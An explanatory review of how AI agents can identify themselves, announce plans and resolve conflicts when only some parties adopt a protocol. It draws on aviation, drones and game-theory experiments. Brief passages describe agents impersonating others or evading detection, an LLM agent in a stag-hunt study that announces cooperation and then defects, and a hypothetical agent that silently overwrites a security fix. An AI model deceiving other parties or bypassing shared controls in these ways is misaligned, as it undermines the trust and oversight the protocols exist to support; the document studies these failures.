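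A site can learn far more from a missing signature when the visitor claims to be a particular agent. If an operator announces that it signs every request, an unsigned request in its name is almost certainly from an impostor. But this works only if the operator signs nearly everything. Suppose it sends 10,000 requests a day and signs 95 per cent of them, while impostors send another 100 unsigned requests in its name. Of the 600 unsigned requests, 500 are genuine, so a site that rejected them all would mostly turn away the operator's own customers. Google and Meta sign only some of their agents' requests, so sites cannot yet treat an unsigned request in either company's name as fake.

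### Why silence does not become damning

Missing signatures would be more informative if honest operators felt pressure to sign. A well-known argument in economics predicts such pressure. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can choose to prove it to buyers.

Imagine five sellers, each with one used server. The servers have one, two, three, four and five years of life left, and each seller can show buyers a reliable test report at no cost. If nobody shows a report, buyers assume the average of three years and pay for that. The sellers with four and five years left can get a better price by showing their reports. Buyers then expect an average of two years from the remaining sellers, so the seller with three years shows a report as well. The expected life falls to 1.5 years, and the seller with two years also shows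 a report. Only the worst server is left without one, and buyers correctly infer that it has one year left. Economists call this process unravelling, and it happens here without any law requiring disclosure.

If the argument held for agents, the best operators would sign first, websites would grow warier of unsigned agents, and the next best operators would sign to escape suspicion, until only harmful agents remained unsigned. The argument fails on the open web for several reasons.

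Buyers in the example know that every seller has a report to show. A website's operator cannot assume that every visitor has a signature, because human visitors have none and may be hard to distinguish from unsigned agents. Suppose a site will restrict unsigned visitors only if more than a quarter of them are harmful. In the earlier example, with people included, the harmful share never exceeds 20 per cent, so the site never restricts anyone and agents never come under pressure to sign. At an entrance for software only, the share passes a quarter once more than 40 per cent of benign agents sign, and from then on each new signer makes matters worse for those who have not signed.

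The test report in the theory also measures exactly what buyers care about. A signature shows who controls an address, but not whether the agent will pay its bills or respect the site's rules. Certification of the kind Chan and colleagues propose, or conduct records like Cloudflare's, would make signatures more like the theory's test reports.

An operator that signs its agents' requests has to manage keys, but it may worry more about how sites will treat those agents. A site that can recognise an agent can also charge it or block it. Cloudflare sells tools for both, and one of its newer controls blocks agents only on pages that carry advertisements. Amazon has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent's access to Amazon's store. An operator with honest customers may therefore prefer its agents to pass for ordinary visitors, so a missing signature can indicate commercial caution as well as bad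 intent.

Lastly, the theory requires buyers to notice silence and treat it as a bad sign. A website that doesn't check signatures treats signed and unsigned visitors alike. Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default and to use signatures as a supplement. This is sensible while Google signs only part of its traffic, but it gives other operators little reason to start signing soon. Loosemore would go further and refuse consequential requests from self-declared agents unless the operator has signed them. If many services did this, operators would have a strong reason to sign. However, the rule would not cover an agent that works inside a customer's own browser session, because the service may see only the customer.

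### Detecting agents that do not identify themselves

A site can also try to identify agents itself. Segura of DataDome thinks this is still necessary for Meta's traffic because so few requests carry signatures. The usual method is fingerprinting, in which code on the page records features of the visitor's browser and device, such as graphics and fonts, and often the timing of clicks, typing and scrolling. Software then compares this data with patterns from known people and agents.

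Air traffic controllers have a similar tool in primary radar, which sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. It needs no equipment on the aircraft, so it can find one whose transponder is missing or broken. An echo gives the aircraft's distance and direction, but not its identity and usually not its altitude. Likewise, a fingerprint may show that software is probably operating the browser, and perhaps which product it resembles. The site's operator still does not know who runs the agent, whom it is working for or whether it is malicious.

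Detection and signing are far more useful together than apart. Suppose the shop has the same 1,000 visitors as before, and a detector flags 90 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of people (both rates are invented). If only 20 per cent of benign agents sign, the detector flags 458 unsigned visits, of which 90, or 20 per cent, are harmful, compared with 11 per cent of all unsigned visits. The detector excludes nearly all the people, but most of the visits it flags come from benign agents that have not signed.

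If 95 per cent of benign agents sign, the detector flags about 120 unsigned visits, of which 90, or 75 per cent, are harmful. Without the detector, the harmful share was 19 per cent. Fingerprinting separates people from agents, which gives the shop most of the advantage of a software-only entrance. A site that already runs a good detector therefore has more to gain from wider signing than a site without one.

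The same detector does much worse where agents are rare. On a site with 990 human visitors and ten unsigned agents, it would flag about 20 people and nine agents, so more than two-thirds of those it flagged would be people. An accuracy figure from a test with equal numbers of people and agents would not show this. People who use screen readers or other assistive software may also navigate in unusual ways, and if the detector mistakes this for automation, the same people will repeatedly be among the 2 per cent it wrongly flags.

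Accuracy also depends on which agents the detector has encountered before. A new product or version can produce a fingerprint that matches nothing on record. Agents in the customer's own browser are particularly hard to identify because they use the customer's real device, network address and login, so only their behaviour can reveal them. Loosemore warns that they may be indistinguishable from the customer, and would therefore have services limit important actions regardless of who appears to be taking them.

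### Privacy and anonymous credentials

People may have good reasons for not wanting their agents identified. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays below a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. This request reveals much more about them than browsing airline websites would. Flanagan's main worry is that services could use agents' identifiers, or other information exchanged to establish trust, to link a person's activities across different parts of their life.

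Web Bot Auth has some protection against this. Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company, role or piece of software and never an individual, and the protocol does not authenticate users. Muse's many customers share one signature, so it does not identify any one of them. But a business that signs with its own domain identifies itself. If the company buying servers does this, every seller it asks for a price will know who is asking and might base its quote on that.

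Making users accountable can reduce their privacy. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID lets a site recognise an abusive account without learning the person's name. But if an agent's operator gave every site the same identifier for a user, the sites could combine their records. Using a different identifier for each site would make that harder.

Flanagan also points out that proving authority and proving identity are separate tasks. The server seller needs to know that the agent may spend $10,000, but for some purchases it may not need to know who the agent is buying for.

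*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for a site to admit approved agents without knowing which one it is dealing with. An operator first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the operator meets a published policy. The policy might require the operator to be a registered company or to pay $100. The anchor then issues a signed endorsement. When the agent first visits a site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor. The site, or a moderator acting for it, then gives the agent a credential that is valid for a limited number of requests.

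The proof includes a code that stays the same for a given endorsement, site and period, to stop an agent from collecting a new credential whenever the old one runs out. A second application within the period produces the same code, so the moderator can refuse it. The codes differ between sites, so sites cannot use them to track the agent.

This lets a site limit how much each agent does, or admit only agents that meet some condition. But the site cannot block a particular agent by name, keep a record of its conduct or link its visits to one another. It therefore cannot monitor agents the way Cloudflare now monitors verified bots, and the anchor is left to judge who deserves an endorsement. Rescorla and Barnes accept this tradeoff to make it harder for sites to discriminate against individual bots. They also acknowledge that if registration is cheap and the checks are weak, one operator can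 obtain several credentials and exceed its limit.

The proposal answers only part of Flanagan's objection. It prevents sites from linking visits through the credential, but they may still link them through network addresses or fingerprints. It also cannot hide information the agent must disclose to do its job, such as a delivery address. The proposal is much less mature than Web Bot Auth, and Rescorla and Barnes describe it as a work in progress that has not had significant security analysis. The two designs need not compete, since Meunier also co-wrote the architecture on which the anonymous version relies.

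Anonymity could encourage more agents to identify themselves as approved, because their operators would have less reason to fear being singled out. Anchors might also issue credentials to people, and Rescorla and Barnes note that work on anonymous credentials for human users overlaps with theirs. If 95 per cent of the people and benign agents in the shop example carried a credential, and no harmful agent did, 145 of the 1,000 visits would lack one, and 69 per cent of those would be harmful. The shop would then have a much better reason to turn away visitors without credentials, but 20 of them would be people.

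## Intent signalling: announcing plans to agents that may not listen

A seller that has checked the purchasing agent's signature knows which company runs the agent, but not what the agent will do next. To learn that, the seller needs an announcement it can read and has some reason to believe.

An agent should announce its goal, the resources it needs, an expiry time and the conditions under which its plan will change. Without an expiry time, an agent that crashed could block the stock indefinitely. As a condition, the purchasing agent might say that it will drop its reservation of twelve servers if the price goes above $800 each. MPAC, the protocol from Qian and colleagues, also lets an agent update or withdraw its announcement.

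A car can share much of its plan in a very short message. In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) sent 51-byte messages between vehicles on two Michigan highways. Each message gave the car's lane, limits on its future speed and acceleration, and how long those limits would hold. For example, a message might commit the car to staying in its lane for five seconds at 22 to 25 metres a second. The driver keeps some freedom, but other cars no longer have to allow for sudden braking. A more detailed format, which listed the stretches of road the car would occupy at each moment, took 431 bytes or more, and fewer of those messages arrived.

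### Four classes of cooperation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), or J3216, defines standard terms for road users that exchange messages. It has four classes of cooperation, each requiring more of the participants than the one before.

In status sharing (Class A), a vehicle broadcasts its position, its speed and what its sensors detect. In intent sharing (Class B), it announces what it plans to do. In agreement seeking (Class C), vehicles exchange proposals, including for what the other should do, until they agree on a plan or give up. In prescriptive cooperation (Class D), a vehicle obeys instructions from a party such as a road authority or its fleet's control centre. In the server market, the equivalents would be a seller publishing its stock, an agent announcing a reservation, two agents dividing the stock between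 them, and a marketplace telling each agent where to buy.

| Class | If the sender has not adopted | If the receiver has not adopted | If a third party has not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: status | Others must rely on their own sensors | The receiver misses the warning | Adopters can still report it if they detect it |
| B: intent | Others must guess what it will do | It may move into the sender's path | It may force the sender to change its plan |
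| C: agreement | No negotiation takes place | No negotiation takes place | It may take the gap the others agreed on |
| D: direction | There are no instructions to follow | It carries on as before | It may block a move that others were told to make |

Partial adoption affects status sharing least because adopters can report on non-adopters. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, describes a car that broadcasts the speed of the vehicle in front and a roadside unit that warns of a pedestrian approaching a crossing. Human drivers and pedestrians can take part if they carry a suitable device. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), they cannot take part in prescriptive cooperation (Class D) because the device does not control what they do.

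Intent sharing requires a receiver, but the receiver doesn't need to send anything back. Wang and colleagues simulated a car waiting to merge in front of an approaching one. When the approaching car announced its intentions, the waiting car could be sure for longer that it had room to pull out, even though it sent no messages itself. Nearly all of this benefit remained when only 40 per cent of the messages arrived.

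This doesn't mean that 40 per cent adoption would be enough, because a car without a transmitter sends no messages at all. The approaching car sent ten messages a second, each covering the next ten seconds, so another message soon made up for a lost one.

Wang and colleagues expect that negotiation will not always be feasible while vehicles with different levels of automation share the road. Even when vehicles can negotiate, FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) warns that one may not follow the agreed plan, so every participant has to drive competently whatever the others do. SAE International states that nothing in J3216 implies that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

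### When to believe an announcement

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. In its review of the theory, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) explains that such messages can be informative when the parties' interests are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise they may be "babbling", messages that are unrelated to the sender's plans and that receivers ignore.

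Suppose the purchasing agent (A) and another company's agent (B) each need twelve servers, and two sellers, North and South, have twelve each. If the agents choose different sellers, each gains 10. If they choose the same one, they compete for the same twelve servers and each gains 2.

| | B chooses North | B chooses South |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses North | A 2, B 2 | A 10, B 10 |
| A chooses South | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 2 |

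Without communication, each agent has to pick at random, and they gain 6 on average. If A announces that it will choose North, B's best response is to choose South. A then has nothing to gain from breaking its word, since it would run into B at South. B can therefore believe the announcement without knowing whether A is generally honest.

Now suppose B is a seller's pricing agent. A will buy on either Monday or Tuesday, and B can raise its price on one of those days. If B raises its price on the day A buys, A gains 4 and B gains 10. Otherwise, A gains 10 and B gains 4. If A announced that it would buy on Monday and B acted on this by raising Monday's price, A would do better to buy on Tuesday. B therefore ignores the announcement. Both do best to choose a day at random, and each gains 7 on average.

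Interests can also be partly aligned. Suppose both purchasing agents prefer North because it is cheaper. Each agent gains 10 if it alone chooses North, 6 if it alone chooses South, and 2 if both choose the same one. If only A announces that it will choose North, B should still believe it and settle for South. But if both announce North at the same time, both messages are credible, and they don't determine which agent should give way.

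### When the other agent cannot read it

In the North and South example, if B cannot read A's announcement, B picks at random and A gains 6 on average instead of 10.

Suppose there is also a third seller that always has stock but charges more, so A would gain 7 by buying there. If a share p of rival agents can read announcements, announcing North and going there gives A an average of 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p. This is better than the third seller only if p is above 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, A would gain 6.4 on average, so an agent that took silence as consent would do worse than one that ignored the protocol and paid the higher price.

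Acknowledgements are worth including even in a protocol that does not otherwise need a reply. If A goes to North only when B confirms that it has read the message, and otherwise uses the third seller, A gains 10p + 7(1 − p) on average. At 30 per cent adoption, this raises A's gain from 7.2 to 7.9.

In the pricing example, A loses nothing if B can't read the message, because B would not have believed it anyway.

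### Making promises credible

Some promises would benefit both agents if they could trust each other. Suppose a seller has 24 servers and each agent promises to take only 12. If both keep the promise, each gains 3. If only one tries to take everything, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both try, each gains 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent gains more by breaking its promise whatever the other does, so neither should believe the other.

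A deposit can change the incentives. Suppose each agent gives the marketplace a deposit worth 3, which it loses if it takes more than twelve. If the other agent keeps its promise, an agent now gets 2 for breaking its own and 3 for keeping it. If the other agent breaks its promise, those payoffs are −2 and 0. Both agents should therefore keep their promises, and the same holds for any deposit above 2. But if only A pays a deposit, A will take at most twelve while B takes everything. A should therefore make its deposit conditional on B's, which makes this a two-sided protocol.

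Reputation can replace the deposit if the agents deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that once either agent breaks a promise, neither trusts the other again. An agent that breaks a promise gains 2 today but loses 2 in every later round, because each agent then gets 1 instead of 3. Keeping the promise is worthwhile only if the agents expect at least one more round on average, which requires at least a 50 per cent chance that each round is followed by another.

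The agents must also recognise each other. If there is an 80 per cent chance of another round and a 60 per cent chance that the agents can recognise each other in it, the chance of both is 48 per cent. If agents treat those they don't recognise as newcomers, an agent now gains more by breaking its promise than by keeping it. Reputation therefore depends on agents adopting signatures as well as intent messages.

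Commitment can work even if the other agent has adopted no protocol. If A buys North's twelve servers immediately instead of announcing that it will, B finds the stock gone and goes to South. B does not have to read or believe an announcement, but A gives up the chance to change its mind. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found a similar advantage within teams of eight language-model agents. Teams whose members saw their predecessors' finished work scored 0.72 for quality, compared with 0.51 for teams whose members broadcast their intentions. The study attributes this to the possibility that intentions change, although working in sequence may also have helped.

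### Sharing how a plan would change

Under the *Ripple Effect Protocol* (REP), agents share their decisions along with "sensitivities", which describe how those decisions would change if conditions changed. For example, an agent that orders 120 units might add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10 per cent. The protocol combines the sensitivities from an agent's neighbours into a few figures, such as a target stock level, which guide the agent's next decision. If the whole group must agree on one figure, the protocol takes the median, so that one agent's extreme value cannot shift the result far.

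REP's developers tested it on three tasks. One was the Beer Game, in which a supply chain runs from a retailer to a manufacturer and each stage sees only its own stock and its neighbour's orders. When customer demand doubles, each stage tends to overreact to the one before it. REP cut the total cost by 42 per cent, from $7,300 to $4,251, and orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. In another task, 20 agents had to agree on a time and price for a film. With REP, 70 to 75 per cent agreed, compared with at most 35 per cent without it.

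These two results match the ends of the paper's headline range of 41 to 100 per cent improvement. The gains were smaller in Fishbanks, where twelve fishing companies can exhaust a shared stock of fish. REP improved the measures of sustainability, fish population and coordination by 16 to 29 per cent, and delayed the stock's collapse. Fishbanks is also the task in which participants have the most to gain from misleading each other, but the tasks use different measures, so their gains are difficult to compare directly.

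Agents in the comparison group sent each other their decisions and free-text reasons, a set-up the paper calls A2A. Both groups used the same messaging system, so the tests measure the value of adding sensitivities, not the performance of A2A's own software. All agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with three to five trials per configuration.

Every agent in the REP trials used the protocol, and the design assumes that all of them are cooperative. The results therefore give no direct evidence about partial adoption. The closest test was a version of the film task with 60 per cent of the links between agents missing. Agreement still reached 70 per cent, but it took nine rounds instead of four. But all 20 agents were taking part, and information could travel around the gaps. In the Beer Game's single chain, a distributor without REP would cut the manufacturer off from everything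 the retailer and wholesaler had shared.

### Experiments with unreliable communication

Other experiments with language models have tested agents that mislead or cannot hear everyone. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents played a Stag Hunt. An agent that cooperated by hunting a stag gained 10 if all four did so and nothing otherwise, while an agent that hunted a hare gained 3 regardless. Before each round, every agent broadcast one word.

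When one agent always announced "stag" and then hunted a hare, the group could never succeed. The share of the other agents that hunted a stag fell from 98 per cent in the first round to 43 per cent in the second. By the fifth round, 38 per cent still hunted a stag, which left them worse off.

In tests without a deceiver, El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages agents could see. When agents knew they would see only two neighbours' messages, all four cooperated in 5 per cent of rounds, compared with 70 per cent when everyone could see every message. When the researchers applied the same restriction without telling the agents, all four cooperated every time.

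Knowing about the restriction seems to have reduced cooperation more than the restriction itself. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the agents were cautious because there were players they could not hear. This caution is reasonable, because hunting a stag is worthwhile only if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that all three others will do the same. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67 per cent likely to cooperate. The comparison is flawed, however, because the agents that were not told about the restriction were also not told how many players there were, so they had less reason to suspect that anyone was missing.

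Groups that need only a majority are more robust. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had five agents play a stag hunt that needed only three hunters, and reversed some of the agents' actions. The group succeeded in 97 per cent of rounds with one agent reversed and 12 per cent with four. Most of this fall came directly from the reversals. If the agents' original choices had stood, the group would still have succeeded in 78 per cent of the rounds with four reversed.

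Cheap talk can also influence language models when theory predicts it should not. Lorè and colleagues tested four small models on four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that messages increased cooperation by 18 to 23 percentage points. Without messages, however, two of the models mostly alternated between cooperating and not cooperating, even in a game where cooperating was always better. The messages may have made erratic players more consistent without giving them a good reason to trust each other.

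None of these experiments mixed agents that used a messaging protocol with agents that lacked it. Deceptive agents and agents that hear only some of their neighbours can still send messages that others can read, whereas a non-adopter might send none.

### Exchanging drone flight plans

Drone traffic management is a more developed example. Before take-off, the operator's software divides the planned route into volumes, blocks of airspace with a start and end time and some margin for navigation errors. It then uses a shared discovery service to find other operators' plans for the area. If two volumes overlap in space and time, the operator changes the route or delays the flight. According to NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance*, operators can sometimes negotiate to share the space instead. Once the plan has no conflicts, the operator files it, and later operators plan around it.

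In *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, Evans, Egorov and colleagues (2023) simulated this procedure with different shares of flights taking part. If a new plan overlapped with an approved one, the software delayed the new flight until the conflict disappeared. With full participation, the exchange prevented about 99 per cent of collisions between drones, even though they sometimes strayed from their volumes.

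At 75 per cent participation, the benefit fell by 25 per cent in simple traffic spread evenly over an area and by 41 per cent in a realistic mix of flights over Denver. The p² formula for a two-sided protocol predicts a fall of 44 per cent, close to the Denver result. The smaller fall in the simple traffic is harder to explain, because its even spread should suit the formula's assumption of random meetings.

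In the Denver simulation, about 42 per cent of the original collisions remained when 75 per cent of flights participated, compared with 1 per cent at full participation. As a two-sided protocol works better between adopters, a larger share of the remaining accidents involves non-adopters.

The plan exchange cannot reveal a hobbyist's drone or a helicopter whose operator has filed no plan. Drones therefore need another way to detect these aircraft, such as cameras, radar, or, if the other aircraft broadcasts its position, ADS-B In. NASA treats plan exchange as only the first layer of separation, and ASTM International's *ASTM F3548-21* (2021), the technical standard for it, limits its safety case to conflicts between plans.

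The United States has not yet settled who is responsible for the remaining encounters. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a government audit found gaps in the aviation regulator's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will communicate and avoid each other. It also reports that a proposed rule would make some aircraft that do not broadcast give way to drones.

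### The cost of revealing plans

Announcing a plan can weaken the sender's bargaining position. If the purchasing agent tells a seller that it won't pay more than $800 a server, the seller has little reason to charge less. In the pricing example, A gains 7 on average when B ignores its announcements, but only 4 if a protocol forces A to reveal the true day. Buyers like A would therefore have a good reason not to adopt such a protocol.

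An agent reveals even more when it shares its sensitivities. In the film task, an agent might tell its neighbours that "price matters more than timing" and that it has a tight budget. This helps friends choose a film, but a cinema could use the same information to offer an inconvenient showing at a small discount. Individuals also lose privacy. In Flanagan's example, a traveller's flight request would reveal a medical condition and a secret job interview.

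An agent could send its plans only to a coordinator, which would tell other agents only about overlaps. The agent's owner would then have to trust the coordinator. The agent could instead make a vague announcement, such as that it may buy up to 24 servers from either North or South this afternoon. That hides its real plan, but agents that act on the announcement will avoid both sellers.

A sender can also use a vague plan to claim more than it needs. If earlier plans have priority, as in Evans and colleagues' simulation, a drone operator can gain an advantage by filing early and reserving more airspace than it will use. CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* used simulations and live flights to study how to set priorities fairly when flight plans conflict. A fee or deposit for each reservation would discourage excessive claims but also give operators another reason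 to stay outside the exchange.

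## Conflict resolution: who yields when one party does not follow the rules

If two purchasing agents plan to take the same twelve servers, one of them has to give way. A rule for choosing which agent yields may fail if only one of them follows it. The best measurements of this problem come from TCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers have simulated it in millions of encounters, including many in which the other aircraft lacks TCAS or its pilot ignores the system's instructions.

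### How TCAS chooses a direction

TCAS interrogates nearby transponders by radio about once a second. Their replies give each aircraft's distance and usually its altitude. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. Distance alone would be a poor guide, because two airliners closing head-on at 900 knots cover 12 nautical miles in 48 seconds, while one slowly overtaking another may stay a few miles behind it for a long time.

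At cruising height, TCAS alerts the crew to the other aircraft about 48 seconds before closest approach. At about 35 seconds, if the two aircraft are close in altitude or soon will be, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

TCAS chooses between climbing and descending by projecting the other aircraft's path and calculating how much vertical separation its own aircraft would gain each way. It assumes that the pilot will react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. It normally picks the direction that gives more separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can gain enough separation without doing so.

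When both aircraft have TCAS, the first to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If they choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. If no message arrives, TCAS chooses from the positions and speeds alone, as it does when the other aircraft has no TCAS. The messages therefore improve a decision that each aircraft can already make by itself.

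### Three kinds of uncooperative aircraft

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters based on nine months of US radar data. They calculated the risk ratio, the number of near-collisions with TCAS as a percentage of the number without it. A near-collision is when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also reproduced results from an earlier model of European traffic.

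| The other aircraft | Risk ratio, US model | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS, and its pilot obeys | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Has TCAS, but its pilot ignores it | 9.6% | 20.2% |
| Has only a transponder that reports altitude | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| Has no working transponder | 100% | 100% |

The last row needs no simulation, because TCAS cannot detect such an aircraft. If the other aircraft has a transponder that does not report altitude, TCAS can alert the crew to look for the aircraft but cannot tell them whether to climb or descend.

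TCAS still removes almost 88 per cent of the risk in the US model when the other aircraft has only an altitude-reporting transponder. The figures for the European model are worse mainly because more of its aircraft were climbing or descending, which makes their paths harder to predict.

TCAS is therefore a one-sided protocol that works better when both aircraft have it, provided that every aircraft carries a suitable transponder. If all do, half also have TCAS, and aircraft meet at random, then about 32 per cent of the original risk remains on the US figures. If TCAS worked only between two equipped aircraft, as some designs from around 1970 did, 75 per cent would remain.

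When one pilot ignores a TCAS advisory, the aircraft that obeys sometimes moves into the path of the one that was supposed to move too. TCAS causes some near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened. When both pilots obey, these equal 0.3 per cent of the number that would occur without TCAS. When one pilot ignores the advisory, they rise about 14-fold, to 4.3 per cent, and make up nearly half of the remaining risk.

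Crews often fly TCAS advisories incorrectly, according to Michalski and Drozdowski's (2022) study of radar recordings for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management. Some aircraft also operate with TCAS out of service or set only to alert the crew. In a separate EUROCONTROL review of 90 cases in which aircraft came too close, two of the seven most severe involved a crew that had not followed an advisory.

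In three busy European terminal areas in the winter of 2007–08, crews obeyed 60 per cent of climb and descend advisories. If both aircraft in every encounter had TCAS and each crew independently had a 60 per cent chance of obeying, 21 per cent of the risk would remain, based on the US figures, compared with 1.6 per cent if every crew obeyed. Three-quarters of the remaining risk would come from the 16 per cent of encounters in which neither crew obeyed. This estimate is rough because it treats a late or weak response as no response.

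One remedy is to have the autopilot follow TCAS advisories, rather than leave the decision to the pilot. Airbus has done this on some aircraft, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research body, has studied doing the same for other manufacturers' aircraft.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels and a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS and were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the same centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

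Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS alerted both crews to traffic. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The Tupolev's crew began to descend just as TCAS issued advisories, 36 seconds before the collision, for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

The Boeing's crew obeyed within about two seconds. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS said to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying pulled back on the control column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. But the controller, who did not know what TCAS had advised, repeated the instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed the column forward again.

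With 22 seconds left, TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster. They reported their TCAS descent to Zurich nine seconds later. With eight seconds left, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, and the copilot said again that it was telling them to climb. In the last second, the Tupolev's crew pulled back hard on the column. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet from 36,000 feet when they collided. If either had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the gap would have been wider still. The collision happened because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both instructions were to descend.

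A rule that works when everyone follows it can therefore fail when only some do, and the result can be worse than if no one had followed it. If neither crew had followed TCAS, the controller's late instruction would have been enough to prevent the collision. This doesn't mean that the aircraft would have been safer without TCAS in general. If the controller had given no instruction, only TCAS or the pilots seeing each other's aircraft could have prevented a collision at 36,000 feet.

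The Tupolev's crew were working under TCAS regulations and procedures that the BFU found incomplete and partly contradictory. The BFU also blamed the air navigation company for tolerating having only one controller at work during quiet periods at night. Under current US guidance, pilots should follow a TCAS advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and controllers should not contradict an advisory once a crew has reported it.

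### Reacting when the other aircraft disobeys

TCAS could have helped by reversing its advisory and instructing the Boeing's crew to climb. Version 7.0, then in use, could reverse advisories but often failed to when two aircraft were descending or climbing together at almost the same altitude. It instructed the crew to descend faster instead. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated that this fault, together with an advisory that pilots often misunderstood, could cause a collision in European airspace every three years.

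Version 7.1 of TCAS checks whether the other aircraft is moving as expected and reverses the advisory sooner if it is not. When one pilot ignored TCAS, this cut the risk ratio from 23.1 to 20.2 per cent in the European model, but only from 9.9 to 9.6 per cent in the US one. The US improvement was about two-thirds as large when only one of the two aircraft had the new version, so Espindle and colleagues expected benefits even while some aircraft still used the old one.

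ACAS Xa, a newer system, is the version of the ACAS X family intended to replace TCAS on airliners. It selects advisories by mathematical optimisation instead of TCAS's fixed rules. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) added it to the international standards for aviation equipment.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa with TCAS 7.1 in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The optimised ACAS Xa improved safety by 16 to 24 per cent when all pilots obeyed, and by about 47 per cent when one pilot did not, which was the situation where TCAS was weakest.

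TCAS 7.1 did better than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both pilots obeyed it. In some of these encounters, ACAS Xa told an aircraft to level off only after crossing the other's altitude, which left them too close together. The risk was very low with either system, and EUROCONTROL judged the loss much smaller than the overall gain from ACAS Xa.

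ACAS Xa also checks the positions that other aircraft report. If an aircraft has ADS-B Out, ACAS Xa normally uses the aircraft's broadcast position, which is more accurate than one calculated from interrogations. But it continues to interrogate the aircraft's transponder and track it independently. If the two tracks disagree, ACAS Xa relies on the interrogations instead of the broadcasts.

### Two agents that declare their edits and one that does not

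MPAC, the protocol from Qian and colleagues, handles conflicts between AI agents that work on shared data. In one demonstration, two agents, Alice and Bob, worked on the same small web application. Alice planned to fix a security bug in how logins expire, and Bob planned to remove duplicated login code. Both declared the files they would change. Two files appeared in both plans, so the coordinator sent a conflict report.

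Each agent consulted a language model separately, and both concluded that the security fix should go first. Alice made the fix. When Bob then tried to save changes, the coordinator rejected them. Under MPAC, each change must carry a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file's contents before the edit. Bob's hash came from the version before Alice's fix, so Bob had to read the new files and redo the work.

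If Alice and Bob had disagreed, either could have escalated the dispute to an arbiter, a role that a third agent played in another demonstration. If no decision had been made by the deadline, the coordinator would have frozen the shared files.

Now suppose that a third agent, Carol, can save directly to the same folder but does not use MPAC. Carol opens a login file before Alice fixes the security bug in it, then saves an edited copy over Alice's version, which brings the bug back. The coordinator has received no declaration from Carol, so it reports no conflict and still lists the bug as fixed.

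If the coordinator compares Bob's fingerprint only with the last version saved through MPAC, the fingerprint will match, and Bob's next change will erase Carol's work without warning. A freeze would not help, because it would stop Alice and Bob while Carol kept editing.

| What MPAC provides | Between Alice and Bob | When Carol saves directly |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of overlapping plans | Yes | No, because Carol declares nothing |
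| Rejection of changes based on old versions | Yes | Only if the storage system checks versions |
| Frozen files that stay unchanged | Yes | Only if the storage system blocks Carol |
| A record of who changed what | Yes | Only if the storage system identifies Carol |
| A binding decision on who yields | Yes | No, unless the storage system enforces it |

The storage system can restore most of these guarantees by rejecting any change that does not start from the current version. Carol's save will then fail, even though Carol has not adopted MPAC. But Carol could still read the latest version and make a change that contradicts Alice's plan. To prevent that, the storage system would have to accept changes only through the coordinator. Carol would then have to adopt the protocol or lose the ability to edit, which gives the storage owner control over who can edit.

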